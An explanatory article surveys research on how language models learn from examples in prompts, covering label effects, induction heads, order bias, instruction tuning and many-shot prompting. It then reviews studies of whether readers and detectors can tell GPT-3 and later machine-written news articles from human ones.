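| Change to the examples | Typical effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Random answers from the correct set of labels | Down 0–5 points |
| Random English words as labels | Down 5–16 points |
| Unrelated sentences in place of the questions | Down 3–16 points |
| Questions without answers, or answers without questions | Close to or below the score with no examples |

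The figure for random English words applies to the usual method, in which a program scores each label by its probability after the question. Min and colleagues also tried scoring the question by its probability after each label, and the loss was at most 2 points. Showing the possible labels in the examples matters less with this second method because the model doesn't have to produce one.

They conclude that these models did not learn new tasks from the prompt, if learning means working out from the examples which answer goes with which question. The models had already learned in training to link a cheerful review with the word "positive". The prompt gave them the type of input, the set of possible answers and the layout.

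Some results differ greatly from the average. On a set of financial news sentences, random labels lowered one model's score by nearly 14 points. Random labels are also a fairly mild test, since with two possible answers about half of them are right by chance. A harder test makes every label wrong, so that the examples consistently show the opposite rule.

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Wei and colleagues at Google tested whether models follow the labels in their examples. They flipped those labels, so that good reviews were "negative" and bad ones "positive", but scored the model's answers against the true labels. A model that followed the flipped examples would therefore score below 50 per cent, while one that ignored them would keep its normal score. With every label flipped, the score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a successor to GPT-3, fell from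 90.3 per cent to 22.5, which means it followed the new rule most of the time.

With the labels reversed, the original GPT-3's accuracy fell only to about the level of guessing. Its answers no longer reliably followed the labels' usual meaning, but they didn't follow the reversed meaning either. The smallest models' accuracy hardly changed. Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern when they replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which have no usual meaning for a model to use. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the 8-billion and 62-billion-parameter versions of Google's PaLM were close to guessing, while the 540-billion version did well.

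Other researchers have repeated the central result. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that flipped labels usually made two other families of models, LLaMA and Falcon, significantly worse. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) again found that larger models were easier to sway, both with and without instruction tuning. The conclusion that correct answers matter little was therefore reasonable for the models of 2020 but does not hold for larger ones. In practice, a careless mistake in an example is more likely to affect a larger model, because the examples influence it more.

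### Induction heads

Neither set of experiments shows what happens inside the model. GPT-3 and most later language models are transformers, which process text in a series of layers. For every token, the model holds a list of numbers that each layer updates. Components called attention heads do part of this updating. An attention head calculates how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, then adds information from the most relevant tokens to the current token's list.

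Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a particular kind of head at the AI company Anthropic. An induction head completes a sequence by repeating what came next the last time. One of their test passages is the opening of *Harry Potter*, where the name "Dursleys" occurs several times and takes up three tokens, "D", "urs" and "leys". The process goes like this:

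1. The first time the name appears, a head in an early layer copies information about each token into the next one. The numbers for "leys" now include the fact that "urs" came before it.
2. When the name begins again later on, the current token is "urs". An induction head in a later layer compares it with the information stored at every earlier position and finds the match at "leys".
3. The induction head raises the probability that "leys" will come next.

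The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random ones that never occurred together in training. But after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", models with induction heads became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because the rule predicted "Dursley" again.

Olsson and colleagues examined 34 models at many points during training. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. The gap was small early in training, then grew abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, until models typically gave the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability they gave the correct 50th. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models showed neither the abrupt improvement nor induction heads, because an induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer.

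Induction heads and better in-context learning could appear together without one causing the other, so the researchers tested the link directly. When they changed the design so that a single layer could form induction heads, one-layer models showed the same improvement. They also switched off individual heads in trained models. In small attention-only models, removing induction heads eliminated nearly all the in-context learning.

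Repeating exact words isn't enough for few-shot prompts, where each new answer is usually different. But some induction heads also matched looser patterns, which is much closer to what these prompts require. The researchers tested a 13-billion-parameter model on lines such as "June grape: 1", "blue pear: 3" and "March snake: 0", in which the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with a fruit or an animal. When the model had to supply the next number, one head directed about 65 per cent of its attention to earlier lines of the same type as the current one.

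The evidence is strong for small models but weaker for large ones, because Olsson and colleagues did not switch off heads in their largest models, and other useful components may have formed at the same time as these heads. Their measure also covers more than few-shot learning, since any long text becomes easier to predict as names and phrases recur.

In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to guessing on artificial sequences, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect. A 3-billion-parameter model lost most of its accuracy but still beat chance, which suggests that larger models have additional methods. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the training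 time needed for induction heads to form in a simplified transformer grew with the square of the input length, so doubling the length roughly quadrupled the time.

### Training inside a single pass

Another proposal is that models learn from examples in a prompt through a process like gradient descent, the method used in ordinary training. Gradient descent measures a model's error on some examples and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. According to *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022), an attention layer can reproduce the effect of such a step while processing a prompt, without changing the transformer's own weights.

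Their tasks involve numbers. In the simplest possible case, the prompt has two examples, 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and asks what 3 goes to. The rule has the form y = wx, and a learner that starts with w = 0 has to find w. With N examples, one step of gradient descent on the average squared error predicts

y = (η ÷ N) × Σ yᵢ(xᵢ × x)

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Here the sum is 2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3), or 30. Dividing by the two examples gives 15, and a learning rate of 0.4 gives the right answer, 6. The formula adds up the answers in the examples, weighting each by how well its input matches the new one. Attention heads compute weighted sums of this kind, which is why one layer can do the job.

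To test whether a model would actually learn to do this, Von Oswald and colleagues trained transformers on large numbers of these problems, usually with ten examples each and a new rule every time. A single attention layer learned to perform identically to one step of gradient descent, and its weights matched those the researchers had worked out in advance. Training also produced a suitable learning rate. Models with several layers did better than plain gradient descent by adding a correction at each step.

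This evidence is impressive, but it covers a very narrow task. The researchers trained their models only on number problems and, for the main result, removed a standard part of the attention calculation. They expect their findings to explain only "a limited part of a complex process". The details are disputed even for these problems. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers use a faster method, which uses both the slope of the error and how that slope changes.

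### Do the explanations conflict?

These accounts largely explain different things. The Bayesian account describes which continuation a good predictor should favour, while induction heads and gradient descent are possible ways for a model to compute it. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that induction heads could be a special case of gradient descent. A model could use all of these methods at once.

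Researchers disagree over whether a prompt can teach a model something new. The models that Xie and colleagues trained failed on unfamiliar concepts, but transformers trained on number problems solved ones with rules that were not in their training data. One could reply that those transformers had been trained on a vast number of similar rules, so they only had to identify a familiar type of problem and fill in the numbers. How much counts as new learning depends on how broadly one defines a task, and I doubt any experiment could settle that.

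The role of attention is also uncertain. Xie and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older type of network without attention heads, on their artificial data. In the setting with the smallest vocabulary, it scored 95.8 per cent, while their largest transformer scored 84.7. Induction heads therefore cannot be the only way to learn from a prompt, although they may still be the main way transformers do it.

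The disagreement matters less for news writing. GPT-3's training text included a lot of news, so the model did not need three example articles to learn what news is. The examples had to show that another article should come next and what layout it should have.

### Order, balance and wording

Models turned out to be unreliable at identifying a task from a few examples. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four film reviews labelled positive or negative, then asked it to classify others. Accuracy ranged from 54.3 per cent, barely above guessing, to 93.4 per cent, depending on the order of the four reviews.

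They traced most of this to three biases:

- The model favoured whichever label was most common in the examples.
- It favoured labels near the end of the prompt. With three positive reviews followed by one negative, it called nearly 90 per cent of new reviews negative.
- It favoured words that were common in its training text. When sorting encyclopaedia entries into 14 equally common types, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

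The biases also affected answers the model wrote itself. In a test of factual knowledge with four examples, half of its answers repeated one of the four answers in the prompt, when only a quarter should have. This repetition helps explain why one example is sometimes worse than none. On the encyclopaedia test, average accuracy fell from 36.0 per cent with no examples to 25.9 per cent with one, and Zhao and colleagues found that such drops happened because the model repeated the single label it had seen.

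The wording of the prompt also affected results on the film review task. Of 15 layouts, including questions and answers, conversations and imitation web pages, some worked better than others on average. With every layout, though, the results still depended heavily on the choice of examples.

They measured the bias by replacing the new review with "N/A", which is neither good nor bad. In one case the model still gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8 per cent. To remove the bias, a program can divide each label's probability for the real review by its probability for "N/A", much as Brown and colleagues had done with the word "Answer:" on three benchmarks. This raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points and made the results less dependent on the prompt, but it works best when there is a short list of possible answers and would do little for a 200-word article.

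A larger model helped with some tasks. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) compared different orders and choices of examples across several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. The table shows average accuracy, followed by the standard deviation, which measures how much accuracy varied between prompts.

| Model | Film reviews: positive or negative? | Sentences: opinion or fact? |
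|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 66.8 ± 10.8 | 59.7 ± 10.4 |
| GPT-3, 2.7 billion | 78.0 ± 10.7 | 49.1 ± 2.9 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 93.9 ± 0.6 | 71.2 ± 7.3 |

On film reviews, the full GPT-3 was accurate with almost any prompt. On the other task it still varied a lot, even though the researchers tried fewer prompts with it because of the cost. (The smaller GPT-3 varied little there only because it was guessing throughout.)

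An order of examples that works well with one model may work poorly with another. One order gave 88.7 per cent accuracy with the largest GPT-2 but 51.6 per cent with the next size down. The rankings of the 24 possible orders had a correlation of only 0.05 between the 2.7-billion and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues got better results by having the model write its own unlabelled test questions, then choosing orders that did not lead it to give the same answer to nearly all of them. This improved accuracy by 13 per cent in relative terms.

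The order of examples still affects results in models newer than GPT-3. *Order Matters* (2025) aimed to separate the effect of choosing examples from the effect of arranging them. It reports that strong examples often give weak results in a poor order, and that an order that works well everywhere is hard to find. Anyone using examples for an important task should therefore test several orders on their chosen model, and test again when they change models.

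### From examples to plain requests

OpenAI's answer to the difficulty of prompting a base model was to train it further. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe how they turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, an instruction-tuned model. They hired about 40 people to write and judge responses, and trained in three stages:

1. The contractors wrote good responses to a range of prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts, some from the contractors and some from OpenAI's customers.
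2. For another 33,000 prompts, the model produced several responses and the contractors ranked them from best to worst. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people would prefer.
3. InstructGPT then wrote responses to 31,000 more prompts. The reward model scored them, and a training program adjusted InstructGPT's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

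The whole process is now usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, though strictly the name refers only to the use of the rankings. Some of the prompts in the first stage contained examples, so InstructGPT was trained on few-shot prompts as well as plain instructions.

In 85 per cent of comparisons, the contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a few-shot prompt to help it follow instructions, the contractors still preferred InstructGPT 71 per cent of the time, so the examples recovered only part of what training added. They preferred even an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3.

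The judges came from the same group whose preferences were used to train InstructGPT, which could have biased them towards it. But contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred it about as often. The prompts were closer to ordinary use than most benchmarks are. Nearly 46 per cent were requests to write something, and only 3.5 per cent were requests for classification.

In the earlier calculation, instruction tuning changes the starting odds. Given the prompt "Write a news story about the library closure", a base model spreads its probability across the many kinds of document that could contain that sentence. An instruction-tuned model gives a very high probability to the kind in which the story comes next. Min and colleagues similarly proposed that instructions and examples have largely the same role, which is to bring out an ability the model already has.

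Instruction tuning had some drawbacks. InstructGPT initially did worse than GPT-3 on several benchmarks, including a reading test and translation from French, until the researchers mixed ordinary text prediction back into the training. Instruction tuning may also affect how a model uses examples. Wei and colleagues found that Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM tuned on instructions, was better than PaLM at learning meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar". When all the labels in the examples were flipped, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31 per cent, below chance, because it followed the flipped labels. Flan-PaLM's never fell below chance. Tuning had strengthened the model's reliance on the usual meanings of the labels more than its ability to learn from examples.

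This cannot be true of every instruction-tuned model, because text-davinci-002, which readily followed flipped labels, belongs to the InstructGPT family. The two companies used different methods and different base models, and the experiments do not show which difference was responsible. If an editor's labels have an unusual meaning, such as a "features" section that excludes interviews, it is safer to state the rule in the request than to rely on the model to infer it from examples.

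### Hundreds of examples

GPT-3's context window could fit about seven short news articles. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in 2024, could take in a million tokens, enough for more than 3,000 such articles. A prompt that long can contain as many examples as a small fine-tuning dataset. Prompting with that many examples is called many-shot learning.

*Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) tested many-shot learning on models that accept images as well as text. Large numbers of examples gave substantially better results than a few. Gemini 1.5 Pro generally improved in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples, so going from 10 to 100 examples helped about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. OpenAI's GPT-4o also improved on most datasets, but less steadily.

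Min and colleagues, by contrast, had found little improvement beyond eight examples. Both results could be right if a model needs only a few examples to identify the task and layout but can keep picking up finer distinctions from hundreds, provided it is good enough at learning from them. The difference could also come from the tasks, since the many-shot experiments used images and Min and colleagues used text.

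Long prompts add computation to every request, because the model has to process the examples again each time unless the provider stores the intermediate results. Fine-tuning requires its extra computation at the start, which makes it more attractive for an organisation that repeats one task many thousands of times. For a task that changes every week, editing a prompt is easier.

### What examples are still good for

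A current model will write a headline or a 300-word match report on request. Examples are most likely to help with things that are hard to describe in the request. A newspaper can easily state its rules on length and tense, but would find it much harder to explain how dry its jokes are or how soon a court report should get to the verdict. Including three published stories in the prompt may convey these better than a page of rules.

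The evidence that examples help a model match a house style is mostly indirect. In experiments by Min and colleagues, layout and the type of text were among the most useful things models got from examples, and results with many-shot prompts show that newer models can get more out of a prompt than GPT-3 did. But these studies scored right and wrong answers, mainly in classification, and did not measure whether a story matched a house style. A newsroom would have to test this itself by asking its editors to judge stories written with and without examples, without telling them which were which.

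The older findings also suggest that a model may copy details from the sample stories along with their style. GPT-3 tended to repeat answers from its prompt, especially the last ones, and induction heads make repetition easy. If all three sample stories are about court cases and quote a police officer in the second paragraph, a model may add a police officer to a story that didn't involve one. Samples on different subjects make the shared style easier to separate from the details of any one story.

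## How was GPT-3 made to write news articles, and could readers tell?

Brown and colleagues prompted GPT-3 to write news articles by giving it three existing articles, followed by the title and subtitle of a fourth. They then asked people whether a human or a machine had written the result. People were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Clark, August and colleagues ran a similar test a year later in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), and people were right 49.9 per cent of the time.

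These results are good evidence that ordinary readers at the time could not recognise a short GPT-3 article from its text alone. They are much weaker evidence about few-shot learning, because neither study had GPT-3 write articles without examples.

### Why the prompt contained articles

The usual way to prompt GPT-2 was to give it a human-written first sentence. This worked less well with GPT-3, which often continued the sentence as if it were a tweet and added replies or follow-up tweets. Brown and colleagues attributed this to GPT-3's training text, which had a much smaller share of news than GPT-2's.

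Complete articles in the prompt make news far more probable, as in the earlier calculation with headlines and tweets. In outline, the prompt looked like this:

```
Title: [title of a published article]
Subtitle: [its subtitle]
Article: [its full text, about 200 words]

[two more published articles in the same form]

Title: Council Votes to Close Mill Road Library
Subtitle: Repairs would have cost $2 million
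Article:
```

GPT-3 continued from the last line. Brown and colleagues report that it could now "reliably" produce short news-style articles. They give no figures for how often it wrote tweets before or after this change, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

### The quiz

The researchers arbitrarily chose 25 titles and subtitles from articles that the news site Newser published in early 2020. None of the articles was in GPT-3's training data. According to Newser's *Who We Are*, its editors pick stories from other outlets and condense them into short briefs.

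All eight sizes of GPT-3 received the same prompts. Each model wrote five articles for every title, and a program kept the one closest in length to the human version, so nobody could pick the best. The largest model's articles averaged 216 words, the same as the human ones, while the smaller models' averages ranged from 188 to 209.

The researchers recruited 718 people in the United States through Positly, a service that keeps a list of high-performing workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They excluded 97 for failing an "internet check". About 80 people took the quiz for each model and received $12 for roughly an hour's work.

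Each participant judged 25 articles, about half written by people and half by a single model. The quiz had two versions. Each title appeared with the human article in one version and the machine article in the other, so participants could not use its subject to tell which it was. For each article, participants chose one of five answers, from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine", with "I don't know" in the middle. The researchers told them not to look up the articles or anything in them.

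Accuracy is the number of right answers, whether hesitant or confident, divided by the number of answers other than "I don't know". Someone with 12 right answers, 11 wrong ones and two "I don't know"s scores 12 ÷ 23, or 52 per cent.

Low accuracy could mean that participants weren't trying. To check, the researchers gave another group articles from a deliberately bad control model with 160 million parameters, no example articles in its prompt, and more random token sampling.

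| Model | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 86% | 83–90% | 3.6% |
| 125 million | 76% | 72–80% | 4.9% |
| 350 million | 61% | 58–65% | 6.0% |
| 760 million | 68% | 64–72% | 8.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 62% | 59–65% | 7.5% |
| 2.7 billion | 62% | 58–65% | 7.1% |
| 6.7 billion | 60% | 56–63% | 6.2% |
| 13 billion | 55% | 52–58% | 7.1% |
| 175 billion | 52% | 49–54% | 7.8% |

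The control group's 86 per cent accuracy shows that people could spot bad articles. Participants also spent more time on each article as the models got larger, so accuracy does not seem to have fallen because they made less effort.

Articles from larger models were generally harder to detect, but readers' accuracy fell unevenly. More than half of the drop occurred between the two smallest models. Accuracy was then nearly the same at 350 million parameters as at 6.7 billion, a nineteenfold increase, though articles from the 760-million model were easier to detect than those from the 350-million model. A different group of people judged each model, so some of this unevenness may come from differences between the groups. The researchers excluded 24 of the 81 people who judged the 760-million model, far more than in any other group.

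The interval for the full GPT-3 includes 50 per cent, so its readers may have been unable to tell its articles from human ones. The interval for the 13-billion model lies just above 50, but the two intervals overlap, and a gap of three points between separate groups could easily be chance. The paper's significance tests don't show whether these two models differ, because they compare each model with the control, and even the smallest model's articles were much harder to identify than the control's. The quiz is therefore better evidence for a general trend with model size than for anything special about 175 billion parameters.

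### The hardest and easiest articles

Readers' accuracy varied widely between articles. The article they found hardest to identify as machine-written was about a split in the United Methodist Church, and only 12 per cent of answers correctly attributed it to a machine. It cites *The Washington Post* several times, as a brief condensed from another outlet's report might, and contains false claims.

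The article that was easiest to identify as machine-written was about the actor Joaquin Phoenix, who had promised to wear the same tuxedo to every awards event. The subtitle described him only as having "pledged to not change", and GPT-3 wrote that he had promised not to change himself to suit Hollywood. It then had the television host Megyn Kelly tell him "You can change your mind" three times in a row. Even for this article, only 61 per cent of readers' answers were right.

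Roughly 35 people judged each machine article, so these two figures are imprecise, but the gap between them is too wide to be chance. That gap makes the narrow interval around the 52 per cent average less reliable, because Brown and colleagues calculated their intervals from the variation between participants. The intervals show how much the result might change with different readers, but not with 25 different titles. With articles this uneven, another set of titles could have moved the average by more than two or three points.

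### Longer articles

Ippolito and colleagues had found that people get better at detecting machine text as they read more of it, so the 200-word articles in the first test may have been too short. Brown and colleagues therefore ran a second, preliminary test with 12 world news articles that Reuters had published in late 2019. The Reuters articles averaged 569 words, and GPT-3's versions averaged 498.

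This time the prompt had only one example article. The paper doesn't explain why, but two would not have fitted in GPT-3's context window of 2,048 tokens. At about 1.35 tokens per word, two 569-word articles take up about 1,540 tokens, and the new article takes up another 670.

The researchers also tried to make people read more closely by showing each article in three stages, 30 seconds apart, and adding comprehension questions. Readers' accuracy was 88 per cent on the control model's articles and again 52 per cent on GPT-3's, for which nearly 11 per cent of answers were "I don't know".

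GPT-3 did equally well in the second test, which used longer articles from Reuters. This result addresses a possible objection to the first test, that Newser's briefs contain little original reporting and so leave a model less to fake than a news agency's own reporting would. But the second test was small, with only 62 participants left in the GPT-3 group after exclusions, and the interval runs from 48 to 57 per cent. A modest benefit from reading more text could easily fit within that range.

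### What did the examples contribute?

The paper presents these articles as a few-shot result, and the prompts did contain examples. But the study could not measure what the examples added, because no group of readers judged articles that the full GPT-3 wrote without them. Comparing model sizes does not show their effect either, because every size had the same examples.

The fall in readers' accuracy from 86 to 52 per cent does not isolate the effect of the method, because the control model was about a thousand times smaller than GPT-3, had no examples and chose tokens more randomly. Any of these differences could have made its articles worse. The control did serve its purpose of checking that readers were paying attention.

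The nearest thing to a fair comparison is between the control and the 125-million-parameter model, which are close in size. The 125-million-parameter model had the examples and normal randomness, and its articles were ten points harder to detect. Some of that difference may be due to the examples, but the experiment cannot separate their effect from that of randomness. The comparison also involves a very small model, and earlier results suggest that large models often use examples better.

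Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, compared GPT-3's performance with and without examples on a related task. They had the 175-billion-parameter model summarise news articles, first with only an instruction and then with five short examples as well. Human raters judged whether each summary was faithful to the article and scored its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5.

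| | CNN and *Daily Mail*: no examples | Five examples | BBC: no examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful summaries | 76% | 99% | 80% | 69% |
| Coherence | 2.65 | 3.95 | 2.78 | 4.69 |
| Relevance | 3.50 | 4.34 | 3.52 | 4.03 |

Without examples, GPT-3 often didn't follow the instruction. After summarizing a story about an expensive handbag, it added the question "What is the main idea of the article?", as if it were writing a school exercise. As with the tweets, the model continued with a plausible document of the wrong kind. Examples largely fixed this, which suggests they also helped with news articles.

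On the BBC articles, however, the examples made the summaries more coherent but less faithful. Zhang and colleagues attributed similar losses in an instruction-tuned model to poor example summaries. Raters found only 37 per cent of the existing BBC summaries faithful to their articles. GPT-3 seems to have copied this fault from the examples as well as their form.

In another study, *TURINGBENCH*, Uchendu, Ma and colleagues (2021) gave 19 text generators, including GPT-3, only the titles of news articles, mostly about politics, with no examples. Mechanical Turk workers who saw a GPT-3 article on its own called it machine-written 44 per cent of the time. When they had to pick the machine-written article from a pair, they were right 58 per cent of the time.

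The workers' results for GPT-1, a 2018 model with 117 million parameters, were almost the same as for GPT-3, at 40 and 56 per cent. A test that cannot distinguish GPT-3 from a model more than a thousand times smaller is too insensitive to show whether GPT-3 needed examples to fool readers. The test used only 50 articles per model, and the researchers had removed telltale faults such as the same word repeated many times.

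The examples probably mattered a good deal for getting GPT-3 to produce an article at all, but nobody has shown how much they improved the articles once it was writing in the right form.

### Judging the author without checking the facts

Participants in the GPT-3 study had to say who wrote an article, but not whether it was true. If a reader mistook a completely invented article for a journalist's work, this counted only as misjudging its author.

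Participants were not allowed to look anything up, which made the task harder for them than for a suspicious reader with a search engine. GPT-3 had only the title, the subtitle and what it had learned about the subject in training, so it had to make up most details of a recent event. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that factual errors can reveal that a machine wrote an article, but participants could use that clue only if they already knew the facts.

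In another respect the task was easier than ordinary reading, because the participants knew that some of the articles were machine-written and were looking for signs of it. People reading a news site usually aren't. The score of 52 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of how often the public would notice machine-written news, though it reasonably measures how hard it was to identify the articles from the writing alone.

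The type of reader may matter too. Brown and colleagues recruited from the general US population, which suited their aim of finding out how well an average person on the internet would do, but other readers might do better. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) had Mechanical Turk workers and English teachers rate short stories by people and by GPT-2 for qualities such as grammar and coherence. The teachers rated the human stories higher, while the workers rated both about the same unless they saw a human story and a GPT-2 story side by side.

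Many of those workers hardly read the stories. Even among workers with good records, about 42 per cent of ratings came from people who typically took less than 40 seconds per story. The participants in the GPT-3 study were probably more careful, since they did well at spotting the control model's articles, but those articles were bad enough for a quick reader to catch. More careful readers might have scored above 52 per cent on GPT-3's articles.

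### The same test with stories, news and recipes

Clark and colleagues compared GPT-3 with the largest GPT-2 model on three kinds of text: stories beginning "Once upon a time", local news and recipes. They used three examples in every prompt, following Brown and colleagues. For news, the prompt then gave the headline and first sentence of an article from one of 15 local newspapers. Both models had trouble with the format of the news prompts and sometimes started a new headline before finishing the current article.

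They recruited 780 people on Mechanical Turk. Each judged five passages of a little over 100 words, some written by people and some by one of the two models, and could not answer "I don't know".

| Type of text | Accuracy with GPT-2 | Accuracy with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 62% | 48% |
| News | 57% | 51% |
| Recipes | 55% | 50% |
| Overall | 57.9% | 49.9% |

This is a useful check on the original result because the newspapers, participants and researchers were all different. It also shows that three examples were not enough to make every model's writing pass for human, since readers detected GPT-2 slightly more often than chance even though it had the same examples. Later studies with newer models, including *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), have also found that readers do badly, though about 98 per cent of the texts in that study were machine-written.

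In the GPT-3 tests, readers called about two thirds of all passages human, although only half were. They correctly identified just 37 per cent of GPT-3's news articles. An accuracy near 50 per cent can therefore come from a habit of answering "human", which gets most human articles right and most machine articles wrong. Readers were as sure of their answers with GPT-3 as with the weaker GPT-2, choosing "definitely" 52 per cent of the time in the GPT-3 news test and 51 per cent for GPT-2.

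The reasons readers gave help explain why they did so badly. Clark and colleagues sorted the reasons in 150 comments on the GPT-3 tests and found that 47 per cent concerned the form of the text, such as spelling, grammar or style, while only 25 per cent concerned its content. GPT-3's form was already good, so readers were mostly looking at the wrong things. They also drew opposite conclusions from the same feature. Some took spelling mistakes as a sign of a human writer, and others took them as a sign of a machine.

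Many participants underestimated what a model could write. One argued that a human must have written a news passage because it quoted someone, adding "I don't believe AI can interview people yet". But a language model can produce a quotation without interviewing anyone. This mistake is particularly harmful in news, because readers may treat an invented quotation as evidence that a reporter was there.

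Clark and colleagues then tested whether a short lesson would help, using another 1,170 people and three kinds of training:

- Written advice to look for repetition and factual errors, and to be wary of judging by grammar or style, gave an overall accuracy of 52 per cent.
- Three practice passages, each followed by the right answer and an explanation, gave 55 per cent.
- Three practice pairs, each with a human and a machine passage from the same opening, gave 53 per cent.

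Only the practice passages produced a statistically significant improvement overall, and most of it came from stories. On news, accuracy was 53 per cent, two percentage points higher than without training. The training did change what people looked at, as the share of their reasons that concerned content doubled to 50 per cent. But looking at content helps little when readers cannot check it, as with a plausible account of a council meeting in an unfamiliar town.

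## Can readers or software recognise machine-written articles now?

Most readers do little better than guessing, though some people who regularly write with language models do much better. The best AI detectors, programs that estimate whether a model wrote a text, now make very few mistakes on articles written entirely by a person or entirely by a model. Their results are harder to interpret when both have worked on the same article.

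### Ordinary readers

Readers in the GPT-3 tests of 2020 and 2021 were right about half the time, and Loth and colleagues got similar results with newer models. They collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 participants, who rated fragments of news on a scale from certainly machine to certainly human. The average ratings for human and machine text were almost identical. Ratings also showed no clear difference between the six models tested, even though the smallest had only 7 billion parameters.

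This is weaker evidence than the number of participants suggests. About 98 per cent of the fragments came from models, so probably fewer than 50 judgements concerned human writing, too few to detect a modest difference. The newest model, GPT-4o, dates from 2024, and fragments give readers fewer clues than whole articles do. The paper's figures are also inconsistent, because it reports a minimum of 5 fragments per participant and a median of 12, but 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people is about two each.

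In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words each and asked which passage in each pair a person had written. One was the real continuation of an existing text and the other was GPT-4o's continuation of it. Participants who received no feedback during the task were right 55.4 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 52.0 to 58.7). That is slightly better than chance, on a task that is probably easier than judging an article by itself. When these participants were most confident, they were right less than half the time.

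The passages came from many genres, not just news, but studies of other kinds of text have had similar results. Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How different judgment strategies affect accuracy in generative AI text discrimination*, grouped 390 Japanese readers by the clues they said they had used to judge comments on government policy. Accuracy was near chance even in the best group, though the test included only one human text. Professional reading experience does not seem to help much either. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57 per cent of machine-written academic excerpts and 64 per cent of human ones.

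The models that Milička, Loth and Zaitsu tested all date from January 2025 or earlier. Newer models are probably no easier for untrained readers to spot. In earlier work that Zaitsu and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o1 fooled people more often than the less advanced GPT-4o.

### Practised readers

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, found a small group of readers who were very good at recognising machine-written articles. They took 150 non-fiction articles from eight American publications, including the Associated Press and *The New York Times*, and had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro write a counterpart to each with the same title, subtitle and approximate length. Two of the five batches contained machine articles that the researchers had deliberately made harder to recognise.

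Russell and colleagues first asked five freelancers to judge a batch of 60 articles. Four of the freelancers rarely or never used language models for writing. They caught 57 per cent of the machine-written articles but also flagged about half of the human ones, which is close to guessing. The fifth, who edited model output every day, was almost perfect. The researchers then recruited four more people with similar experience, who did about as well on the same batch. The five experienced readers went on to judge all 300 articles without training or feedback.

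| Reader | Machine articles caught | Human articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 88.0% | 12.0% |
| 3 | 59.3% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 97.3% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 93.3% | 1.3% |
| Majority of the five | 99.3% | 0% |

The majority vote of the five readers was wrong about only one article, a machine-written one that they took for human. No individual reader came close to that. On average, the readers caught 87 per cent of the machine-written articles, and if their mistakes were unrelated, a majority vote would catch about 98 per cent. The readers looked at different things, which makes it less likely that three of them would miss the same article.

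Just over half of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, such as models' overuse of "crucial" and "testament". About 36 per cent mentioned sentence structure, including frequent lists of three, and a quarter mentioned grammar, because the human articles had more minor errors. Quotations came up in 22 per cent, often because every speaker sounded like the rest of the article. Other explanations mentioned a lack of surprise or humour.

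The inexperienced readers often looked at the same features but drew the wrong conclusions. For example, they took any fancy word as a sign of a machine and expected people to write more correctly than models.

Some of this skill depends on knowing a particular model. Reader 2, who relied heavily on vocabulary and had never used Claude, mistook 30 per cent of the human articles for machine-written ones in the batch with Claude's articles. Reader 3 took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and caught only 5 of the 30 machine-written articles in the first o1-pro batch. Even practised readers may need to keep learning as models change.

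These results are compatible with the poor performance of ordinary readers. The inexperienced freelancers did badly on the same articles that the experienced ones judged well, so the difference was mainly in the readers. An average over hundreds of ordinary people can also hide a few who are good at the task. In *Real or Fake Text?* (2023), Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues found large differences in skill among students who played a detection game with text mostly from GPT-2. Students who received a detailed guide and extra course credit for high scores improved as they played, while the others did not.

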